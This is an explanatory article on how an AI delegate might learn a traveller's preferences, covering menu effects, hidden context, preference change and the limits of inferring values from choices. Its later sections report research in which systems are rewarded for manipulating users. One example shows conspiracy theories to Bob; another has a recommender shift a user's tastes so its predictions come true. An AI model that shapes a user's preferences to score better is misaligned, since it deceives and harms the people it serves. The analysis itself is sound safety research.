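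It is harder to explain through random variation why an option's share would rise when another is added. If a traveller's valuations vary randomly from trip to trip but don't depend on the menu, adding a flight can't raise the share of any existing flight. This property is called *regularity*, and the attraction effect violates it.

### Letting the weights depend on the menu

Tomlinson and Benson repair the logit model by letting the weights shift with the average features of the menu. A diner choosing among expensive restaurants might care more about the wine list, and one choosing among fast-food places might care more about speed. If *x*ᵢ is the list of option *i*'s features and *x̄* is the average of these lists over the menu *C*, their *linear context logit* gives option *i* the probability

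P(*i* | *C*) = exp((*θ* + *A* *x̄*) · *x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp((*θ* + *A* *x̄*) · *x*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over every option *j* on the menu. The list *θ* contains the base weights. The matrix *A* contains one number for every pair of features, which says how much the weight on one feature changes when the menu's average on the other goes up by one. If *A* is zero, this is the ordinary logit model.

Suppose the weight on a dollar is always −0.02 and the weight on an hour is −(0.4 + 0.001 × the average fare on the menu). On a menu with fares of $400 and $550, the average is $475 and the weight on an hour is −0.875, so an hour is worth $43.75. On a menu with an average fare of $800, an hour is worth $60.

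The extra flexibility requires more varied data. The model has six numbers to estimate instead of two when there are two objectives, and 30 instead of five when there are five. Tomlinson and Benson prove that the model with two objectives is identifiable only if the record includes at least three menus whose averages do not lie on a straight line. A traveller who always flies the same route may never see such menus.

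The model fitted significantly better than the logit model on four of seven datasets of ordinary choices. The improvement in prediction was smaller. The prediction score is the chosen option's average position in the model's ranking of the menu, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. For more than 276,000 hotel bookings on Expedia, the score improved from 0.386 to 0.380. In a survey about cars it improved from 0.294 to 0.266, and for choices of sushi it did not improve.

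The sushi data give the clearest evidence that the menu changes preferences, because each person saw ten types of sushi picked at random. When more of them were oily, people showed a stronger aversion to oily sushi. On Expedia, people were more willing to pay high prices when many of the hotels had a promotion tag or a high star rating. But someone who wants a luxury hotel will search for one, so a list full of five-star hotels may reflect what the person already wanted rather than change it.

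The car survey is an example of this. The model made it look as though seeing more trucks led people to prefer trucks. Tomlinson and Benson looked up how the survey had worked and found that its designers had shown people vehicles similar to the one they said they planned to buy next. Which explanation is right matters little for predicting choices, but it matters to a delegate because the delegate runs the search itself. Adding a few luxury hotels to the list for completeness does not make the traveller more willing to pay for one.

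The model also does not capture the compromise effect, in which an option gains extra share by being in the middle. If a menu has a 12-hour flight for $400 and an 8-hour flight for $550, and an airline adds a 10-hour flight for $475, the new flight exactly matches the menu's average. The average therefore stays the same, as do all the weights, and the new flight gets only the share that the ordinary logit model would give it.

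Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, use a broader model, which adds up three parts:

value of an option on a menu = features × weights that depend on the menu + effect of comparison with the other options + effect of its position in the list

Li and Zhao's model has a comparison term, which can represent decoys, and a position term, which covers people who tend to pick the option at the top of a list. To show that choices change with the list, they asked 647 people to choose a seller for the same product from two different lists. On one list, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. On the other, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4, so at least a fifth of the participants chose seller 3 from the first list but not from the second. Li and Zhao report that their model predicts choices better than earlier methods do.

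Separating the parts also helps a delegate that has to choose for the user as well as predict the user's choices. It can estimate the effect of an option's position, so that it doesn't mistake that effect for a preference about price or time, and then ignore the effect when it makes a booking.

### One traveller with two exchange rates

Changes in the situation can shift an exchange rate much further. Suppose half of a traveller's trips are for work, when an hour is worth $100 to them, and half are holidays, when an hour is worth $20. A delegate that pools all the trips might estimate $60 an hour. It would then pay $150 to save four hours on any trip, because it values those hours at $240. This leaves the traveller $250 better off on each work trip, where the four hours are worth $400, but $70 worse off on each holiday, where they are worth only $80.

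More bookings would not correct this. They could make the delegate almost certain that this traveller values an hour at $60, although that is not true on any trip.

The purpose of the trip is a *hidden context*, a circumstance that affected the choice but is missing from the delegate's data. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the term also covers the day of the week, which of several people made the choice, and random errors of judgment.

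If the delegate can't find out the purpose of a trip, it should at least use the average gain. Paying the $150 gains $250 if the trip is for work and loses $70 otherwise, so it is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of a work trip is above 22%. But the delegate has to know the two rates to calculate this, and it may not learn even the average from a pooled record of choices.

### What a pooled record teaches

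Suppose now that 60% of the trips are holidays and 40% are for work, and the traveller always picks the best flight for the trip. They choose between Cheap ($400, 12 hours) and Fast ($550, 8 hours). On average, always booking Fast would leave them 0.4 × 250 − 0.6 × 70 = $58 better off per trip than always booking Cheap. But they choose Cheap 60% of the time, so a logit model that gives each flight a single value will rank Cheap higher.

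Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A system trained on everyone's choices will mention the grants less often, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

With more than two options, standard preference learning ranks them by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose an option over another one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a learner that has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and can give each option any value. A model that values flights by a weighted sum is more restricted, so its ranking can differ.

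The Borda count can make the learned order of two flights depend on a third. Suppose the comparisons also include Overpriced ($600, 8 hours), which is never better than Fast. The traveller ranks the flights Fast, Overpriced, Cheap on work trips and Cheap, Fast, Overpriced on holidays.

| Flight | Chosen over Cheap | Chosen over Fast | Chosen over Overpriced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
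| Fast | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Overpriced | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fast now ranks above Cheap, although the traveller still chooses Cheap over Fast 60% of the time. The delegate has created an attraction effect from the choices of a traveller who is not susceptible to decoys. In this example, the change favours the flight with the higher average value only by luck.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking does agree with the average value if the hidden circumstances add random amounts to the options' values, drawn independently for each option from the same reasonably regular distribution. This assumption is plausible for small errors of judgment, but not for the purpose of a trip, which affects the value of a 12-hour flight more than that of an 8-hour one.

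They also prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A choice shows which flight the traveller preferred, but not by how much. If an hour on work trips were worth $40 instead of $100, the traveller would still choose Fast over Cheap on every work trip, so the record of choices between the two would be the same. But Fast would then be worth $10 more than Cheap on work trips and $70 less on holidays, so Cheap would be $38 better on average.

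A delegate can still look for signs that its records leave out something that affects the user's priorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. More data would shrink a posterior to a point, but not this range, because it represents differences between circumstances rather than a shortage of observations. They then calculate how much of the variation in value the recorded features explain. In their main test, some people had judged a chatbot's replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With one version of the method, the explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without labels.

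The estimated ranges can also make a system more cautious. The researchers tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each reply near the bottom of its range did so for 13%, with slightly lower accuracy at judging helpfulness. Caution makes sense when one of the hidden standards is about avoiding harm, but for the traveller, it would be better to find out which trips are for work.

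### Separating the situation from the preference

The most direct remedy is to record the purpose of each trip and estimate two rates. Recording the purpose may be easy if the delegate can see the traveller's calendar. But each estimate then uses only some of the bookings. With half the data for each, the standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large, and every further distinction, such as short trips versus long ones, would divide the data again.

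Forsey-Smerek and colleagues reduce this cost by assuming that the situation changes how much a feature matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. In their example of the robot and the stove, the user puts safety ahead of speed whether the stove is hot or cold. They represent the effect of the situation with *calibrated features*. For each feature φᵢ, such as distance from the stove, the robot learns a function that takes the feature and the full state *s* of the scene and returns an adjusted value φ′ᵢ. The reward is then a weighted sum with fixed weights:

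reward = *θ*₁ × φ′₁(φ₁, *s*) + *θ*₂ × φ′₂(φ₂, *s*) + …

When the stove is cold, the function should return the same value at every distance, so that distance doesn't affect the robot's choices. The robot learns that the stove's temperature matters without being told, using answers to the single-feature questions described earlier, in which users can also say that two scenes are equally good.

For the traveller, the delegate could keep the weight on time at $100 an hour and count each holiday hour as a fifth of an hour. This gives the same bookings as separate rates for work and holidays, but it helps when the traveller's preference changes. If the traveller decides to save money and values an hour at $60 on work trips, the delegate can infer a holiday rate of $12 without seeing another holiday booking. This inference is reliable only if the ratio stays the same.

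The delegate also has to know which feature the situation affects. Suppose an hour is worth five times as many dollars to a traveller on work trips as on holiday. The traveller may be busier, so that each hour matters five times as much, or the employer may be paying, so that each dollar matters only a fifth as much. Choices between price and time cannot distinguish these explanations, but they have different implications for everything else that costs money. A traveller who would pay $30 for extra legroom on holiday would still pay $30 on a work trip under the first explanation, but $150 under the second.

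In simulations with 5 to 10 questions about overall preferences, rewards built on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than those from the best alternative method. The advantage was smaller when the situation affected all three features than when it affected one. The method sometimes failed to learn that a feature had become irrelevant, such as distance from the stove when the stove is off. In the study with 12 people, ratings of how well the robot had captured their preferences improved up to about 50 questions per feature and then levelled off. About half the participants shared one general pattern for each feature, and most of the others had their own patterns.

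Another approach looks up what the user wanted in similar situations. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, introduces CIPHER, a method that Hyk and Saisubramanian compared with their own. When a user edits a writing assistant's draft, CIPHER uses a language model to infer the preference behind the edit and stores a description of it with the situation. For a new draft, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past situations and combines them. CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

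A booking delegate could treat a changed booking as an edit. If it proposes Fast for a family holiday and the traveller switches to Cheap, it learns that saving an hour is worth at most $37.50 to them on trips of that kind. The traveller doesn't have to answer any questions. But a traveller who leaves a booking alone may be satisfied with it or may not have checked it.

The weak point is the measure of similarity. A conference at a beach resort may look like a holiday if trips are compared by destination, and like work if they are compared by calendar entries. Suppose the delegate is booking a holiday and retrieves the three most similar trips, two of them holidays and one a work trip. If it averages their rates, it gets about $47 an hour and pays the $150, which loses the traveller $70. The single wrong match causes this mistake because the work rate is so much higher. Unlike calibrated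 features, this approach also does not separate the traveller's preference from the effect of the situation, so all the stored descriptions go out of date when the traveller's priorities change.

### Which shifts a delegate should follow

A shift in someone's choices deserves respect if it reflects a difference in what they get from the options. Saving four hours is worth more to the traveller before a meeting than before a day on the beach. The employer's rule about expensive bookings also makes a difference of this kind, since it changes what happens to the traveller afterwards. Adding a dominated flight to the list does not, because the flight the traveller takes has the same price, length and seats either way.

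Another reason not to copy menu effects is that sellers can control the menu. Huber and colleagues suggest that a shop could sell more of its $150 jackets by displaying a similar one for $250 that nobody buys. Sellers could easily exploit a delegate that reproduced this behaviour. In the example where the value of an hour depends on the average fare, the traveller values an hour at $43.75 when the fares are $400 and $550. If an airline adds an overpriced $2,000 flight, the average fare rises to $983 and the value of an hour rises to about $69. The delegate would then pay up to $277 to save four hours instead of $175, although the traveller has no useful new option.

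The delegate can avoid this by including menu effects when it estimates the weights and removing them when it decides. It would fit a model like Tomlinson and Benson's to the record, choose one reference menu, and use that menu's exchange rate everywhere. Choosing the reference menu is difficult because the rate depends on it. In the same example, a menu with an average fare of $475 gives $43.75 an hour and one with an average of $800 gives $60. Neither is the traveller's true rate without the menu's influence, because they have never chosen without a menu. Using the fares on a typical trip is therefore a sensible convention rather than a way to find the true rate.

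It is also a mistake to remove a shift that the traveller had good reason for. A delegate that dismissed the employer's rule as a decoy effect would book the $550 flight even when it was the most expensive on the list, and the traveller would have to explain it at work. The delegate could instead ask whether the traveller would still want that flight if the $700 one disappeared. A traveller with such a rule can say no and explain why. But the answer is not conclusive. If people pick the middle option partly because it is easy to justify, they will often have a justification ready even when their choice was due to the other options on the list.

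## Preferences that vary over time or are not yet formed

People sometimes choose differently from one day to the next, even when the options and the situation stay the same. Measuring how often this happens requires giving someone the same choice several times, but most preference surveys include each question only once.

### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One study invited 30 people, and another invited 82, to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain. Six of the pairs came back in every session, in a different layout so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The results cover only the participants who answered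 at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Participants gave their own most common answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, but gave a different answer around 10% to 18% of the time on the controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The group split almost evenly, and participants differed from their own usual answer 14% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer to each of the six pairs every time they saw it.

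Difficulty explains these inconsistent answers better than haste does. On the controversial pairs in the larger study, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair above). They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the features to each person's answers, and people were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logit model predicts the same pattern. Boerstler and colleagues note that these difficult cases are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

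Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, not much more than the 73% to 75% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. Even for a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on only about 88% of pairs. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But a gap would also appear if people kept the same weights and occasionally made mistakes, which the simulated participant never did.

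A larger follow-up provides better evidence of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and models fitted to two different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Lapses that are equally common in every session would not cause this decline. The correlation between agreement and time apart was weak (−0.12), but the study lasted two weeks at most. In all these studies, members of the public made hypothetical decisions for strangers, so the rates may differ when people spend their own money.

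### How accurate a delegate can be

If nothing the delegate can observe explains when someone departs from their usual answer, it does best by always predicting the usual answer. For the controversial pair described above, it would be right 86% of the time, and no model could do better. Across all six repeated pairs in the larger study, the limit is about 93%. Copying the person's previous answer is less accurate. The variation in consistency among participants implies that two answers by the same person to the controversial pair would match only about 80% of the time.

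A delegate's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the person's own choices are. A score of 85% is close to the best possible on controversial pairs but poor on easy ones. Keswani and colleagues found that their models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The models may still have learned the least stable participants' priorities correctly, because erratic answers are hard to predict even with the right weights.

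Predicting someone's choices is also different from choosing well for them. Suppose a traveller books the better of two flights 86% of the time and the worse one by mistake the other 14%. If the traveller's choice consistency is 0.02 per dollar, the flights differ in value by about $91, so the mistakes cost about $13 per booking on average. A delegate that always books the better flight avoids this cost, although its bookings differ from the traveller's 14% of the time.

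### Noise, change and formation

A varying record has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

- The traveller has a stable preference but sometimes misreads a fare or loses concentration. The delegate should then pool the whole record and not react to single departures from the pattern.
- The traveller's preference has changed, perhaps because they now have a child and want to be home sooner. The delegate should then rely on recent choices.
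- The traveller had no settled preference and is forming one by choosing. The delegate should then treat early choices as weak evidence and help the traveller learn what the options are like.

A delegate that confuses noise with a lasting change of mind can make many wrong choices. Suppose the traveller departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, and these departures are noise. A delegate that always copies the latest choice will match the next one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for one that follows the majority. But if the traveller took the cheap flight forty times and then changed their mind for good, the delegate that follows the majority could be wrong on the next forty trips.

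The order of a user's choices helps to distinguish noise from a change in preferences. Suppose a traveller faces the same two flights eight times, and takes the cheap one four times and then the fast one four times. If each choice were a coin toss, this sequence would have a probability of 1 in 256. If the traveller changed their mind once, at a random point and in a random direction, it would have a probability of 1 in 14, which is about 18 times as high. But a run of holidays followed by a run of work trips could produce the same sequence, so the delegate also has to rule out a change in circumstances.

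It is harder to detect that someone is still forming a preference. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have simplified the task because they were tired, in which case their earlier answers represent them better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why those choices changed, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

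### Following a preference that has changed

The simplest way to follow a changing preference is to let old choices count for less. Instead of adding up the logarithms of the choice probabilities, the delegate multiplies each one by a factor that shrinks with age:

weighted log-likelihood = Σ *δ*^(age of the choice) × log P(choice)

Each choice has a weight of *δ* raised to the power of its age, where *δ* is between 0 and 1 and the age is the number of bookings since that choice. With *δ* = 0.9, the latest booking has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one ten bookings ago 0.35. If the traveller's exchange rate changes, seven new bookings are needed to outweigh all the old ones, which takes more than a year for someone who books six flights a year.

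Forgetting also limits how precise the estimate can become. With *δ* = 0.9, even an endless record is only as informative as 19 equally weighted bookings. In the earlier example, 200 bookings gave a standard error of about $3 an hour, so this delegate's standard error would never fall below about $10. With *δ* = 0.8, it takes four new bookings instead of seven to outweigh the old ones, but the standard error stays above $14.

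AI systems that choose their own questions can have particular trouble when a user's preferences change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through a series of questions. When the change came after ten questions, one method for choosing questions recovered quickly if there were only five features. When the change came later, both methods tested recovered slowly and incompletely, and with ten features they often did no better than random questions. This is probably because a system that has almost settled on an answer stops asking questions that could prove it wrong.

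A correction from the user gives the delegate a clearer signal than another choice does. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system around such corrections, called PAHF. It keeps a set of short notes about each user and handles every request in three steps:

1. It looks for relevant notes, and asks the user a question if the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help.
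2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user says that the action was wrong, it rewrites the relevant note or adds a new one.

In one example, the system asks Kate which drink she prefers and notes that she likes Coke. When she is sleepy, it brings her Coke and learns that she prefers tea then. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but by now she wants coffee. The system had no reason to ask first, because its record of her preference seemed complete.

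Liang and colleagues prove that asking questions before acting cannot replace receiving corrections afterwards. Suppose the right action changes once, at a random time, and the delegate sees nothing that reveals when. Without corrections, it will be wrong on at least about a quarter of occasions on average, whatever it does. With corrections, it can update after its first error and make at most one mistake per change. Questions prevent mistakes when the delegate knows that it lacks information. The proof assumes that answers are truthful and that each correction reveals the right action.

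The researchers tested the system on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on shopping tasks with 20. The agents first learned each user's preferences. The researchers then changed those preferences, and the agents had to learn the new ones. The table shows how often each version of the system succeeded on new tasks after each stage, without further feedback.

| Version | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
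|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked questions did worse after preferences changed than the version with no memory. It relied on its old notes and rarely asked again. Adding questions to corrections raised scores after the change by less than four percentage points. The questions helped more at the beginning, when an agent that relied on corrections alone had to learn by making mistakes.

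The simulated preferences changed abruptly and completely. In the household tasks, the new preferences reversed the old ones, so someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. But people's priorities often shift gradually, and a traveller may not complain about a flight that is only slightly wrong. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. It can rewrite a correct note after one careless remark.

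### Helping a preference form

Asking and correcting both assume that the user can recognise the right answer. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may not know that the depth of the tread affects which ground is safe to walk on, and so can't say what depth they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model such people with a system called COPREF. Each simulated user starts with preferences about only a few features of a product and acquires more during the conversation. What it takes depends on the feature:

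- For a *search feature*, such as price, a question is enough because the user already knows what they want.
- For an *experience feature*, such as the style of a neckline, the user may need to see examples.
- For a *credence feature*, such as the type of fabric, the user may need an explanation of the difference.

The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success and did not check whether people would state the same preference a week later.

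COSHOP is a benchmark based on this model, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. An AI agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features they have learned to care about. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly.

The highest score among the five models tested was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest on films (46%) and books (20%). The search itself was not the main difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions could reveal every preference and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

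The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained a technical feature without being asked. Their descriptions of the examples often repeated what the user had already asked for. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with full catalogue descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. More capable models have appeared since, but the improvement suggests that even an older model could do better by telling users more.

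COSHOP models only part of how preferences form. Every simulated user has a target from the start, the conversation reveals which of its features matter, and a preference never changes once it appears. This fits someone discovering what they would have wanted all along, but a real buyer could end up wanting different boots depending on which explanation they hear first.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. An AI system that asks an undecided traveller to choose between two flights may therefore create the preference it then records. Asking again might not reveal this, because the traveller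 may stick to the first answer.

### Hard choices and values without an exchange rate

Sometimes more information would not settle a choice. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses someone who must choose between becoming a physician, a career about helping others, and becoming a philosopher, a career about pursuing truth. The person may find neither better overall, but tossing a coin would also seem wrong. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options *on a par*. On her account, the person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for choosing it, or drift into one without committing.

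If this is right, there is no earlier preference for a delegate to predict. Villiger argues that behaviour would hardly ever reveal that the preference was missing. Someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par might commit to tennis and choose it every time, just like a person who had always preferred it. Someone who drifts without committing might alternate between the two, just like an indifferent person.

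Philosophers often distinguish parity from indifference by improving one option slightly. If two jobs were exactly equally good, an extra $10 a year would make one better, but few people torn between two careers would be swayed by it. A delegate could try a similar test with flights, but noise in the user's choices would make the result hard to interpret. Under the logit model with a consistency of 0.02 per dollar, taking $10 off one of two equally good flights raises the probability that the user chooses it only from 50% to 55%. The delegate would need hundreds of choices to distinguish this from no effect.

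Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a related objection to describing people's values with a single utility function. They argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, so the person has no exchange rate between them. A model can represent this with a range of rates, where the person prefers one option to another only if it is better at every rate in the range. If a traveller's range is $40 to $60 an hour, they would pay $70 to save two hours and refuse to pay $130, but have no preference at $100. Unlike a posterior, this range would not shrink with more data.

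*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a choice between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. A logit model would treat the traveller's varied answers at $100 as a sign of low consistency, unless the traveller could answer "incomparable", as in the model by Drago and colleagues.

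Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, instead of maximising the satisfaction of preferences. For an AI that books travel, these norms might include staying within the budget and never hiding a fee. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that such norms can be incommensurable too. Keeping to the budget may conflict with getting the traveller to a funeral on time, and the role does not determine how to weigh one against the other.

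Villiger also lists less radical explanations of hard choices. People may not know something relevant, in which case there is a preference to discover, or "better" may be a vague word with borderline cases. He suggests that an AI system could flag possible parity when the values differ in kind, neither dominates and the data fit several explanations. But a short booking record usually fits several explanations, and price and comfort arguably differ in kind, so this test could flag a large share of ordinary bookings. Villiger expects parity mostly in life-altering decisions. When choosing between two flights, a system may do little harm by assuming that the traveller trades price against comfort at one rate, but it should leave the choice of a career to the user.

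### When the delegate changes the preference

A delegate can also make its predictions come true by changing what the user wants. Villiger describes a film recommender that keeps suggesting a type of film the user only moderately enjoys. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the user's taste may move towards the recommendations. The system's predictions would then become more accurate even though it had learned nothing.

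Suppose a traveller values an hour at $40, but the delegate estimates $60. It keeps booking fast flights, the traveller gets used to short journeys, and after two years an hour really is worth $60 to them. The delegate now pays $220 to save four hours. This leaves the traveller $20 better off by their current priorities, but $60 worse off by their original ones. If surveyed now, the traveller would give the delegate a good score.

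Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases with a Markov decision process in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function. If *θ*ₜ is the person's state of mind at step *t*, including their preferences, then two obvious ways to score the system are

real-time score = Σ R(what happens at step *t*, judged by *θ*ₜ)

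initial score = Σ R(what happens at step *t*, judged by *θ*₀)

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob doesn't want this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at +100. Over ten steps, the real-time score for showing them every time is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. They show that the best policy by this score is to influence Bob whenever there are more than two steps. Training for long-term satisfaction is enough to reward manipulation, even if the system doesn't intend it.

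The initial score removes this incentive for Bob, but it can lock people into whatever they wanted when the system first learned about them. If Bob already believed the theories, the system would keep showing them to him indefinitely. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts the patient would otherwise have come to question.

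Planning over a shorter period reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either allows influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues also argue that it may not be possible to choose the right definition from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers could describe someone acquiring a harmful belief or a worthwhile interest.

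They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. A booking delegate that discounts old choices will gradually lose the evidence of what the traveller wanted before it started booking for them. It can instead keep the original record for comparison while using recent choices to book, so that a traveller whose rate has risen from $40 to $60 can see the change and say whether they welcome it.

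## Why choices alone do not fix the priorities

A delegate may be unable to tell what a traveller wants even if it has an unlimited record of their bookings and their priorities never change. Every method so far has relied on a rule that connects people's priorities with their choices. In the logit model, for example, the rule is that people usually take the option they value more. The record contains only the choices, so the delegate has to assume the rule, and the same choices can imply different priorities under a different rule.

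### Preference or mistake

Suppose the traveller always books a $400, 12-hour flight instead of a $550, 8-hour one. The natural explanation is that they would rather save $150 than four hours, but a traveller who wanted the faster flight and picked the wrong one every time would leave the same record.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it:

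*p*(*R*) = π

The problem is not a shortage of data. Even if an observer knew what a person would do in every situation, every possible reward function (a description of what the person values) would fit those choices. This is because, for any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) would produce the same choices.

The most troubling alternative is the exact opposite of the truth. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Combining −*p* with −*R* reverses the goal twice, so the behaviour is again π. The traveller's bookings therefore have at least these four explanations:

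| Planner | Reward function | What it means for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R* | Dislikes high fares and long journeys, and takes the better flight |
| Anti-rational | −*R* | Likes high fares and long journeys, and takes the worse flight |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and books out of fixed habit |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else | Wants to make exactly the bookings they make |

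The logit model has the same ambiguity. If the choice consistency and every weight change sign, their products are unchanged, so all the probabilities stay the same. People who fit the model normally require the consistency to be positive, which rules out the anti-rational traveller by assumption.

Without such assumptions, a delegate could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the delegate does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. The delegate cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the user's behaviour.

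Preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not rule out the anti-rational traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original, because its program needs only two extra minus signs. The explanation that the traveller is indifferent is even simpler. Any explanation that fits can be used to compute the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and adding "wants nothing" to the description barely lengthens it.

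A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, in experiments, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would need to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behaviour does not contain this information, partly because people disagree about which choices are irrational. They state this last step as a conjecture. The results also require a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

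People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, including that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values take priority over tastes. For a booking delegate, it may be enough to assume that people usually choose what they want when the options are few and easy to compare. The theorem does not make this assumption unreasonable, but it means that the delegate's developers have to supply it.

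### Preference or belief

A traveller who chooses well given their priorities and beliefs can still mislead the delegate if their beliefs about the options are wrong. Suppose two flights cost the same. One takes 10 hours with a comfortable connection. The other takes 8 hours but has a short connection, and missing it would add 10 hours. The traveller always takes the first flight.

If they care only about their average travel time, they must think the chance of missing the short connection is at least 20%, because 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. But if they know the chance is really 5%, missing the connection must be at least as bad for them as 40 extra hours of travel, because 0.05 × 40 = 2, the number of hours the short connection saves.

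Each of these travellers multiplies a probability by a loss, and the choice depends only on the product, so more choices between similar flights would not tell the travellers apart. Yet the delegate should treat them differently. At a true risk of 5%, the flight with the short connection takes 8.5 hours on average. If the delegate copies the first traveller's choices, that traveller loses an hour and a half per trip. The second traveller would be worse off with the short connection, so the delegate should keep booking the longer flight.

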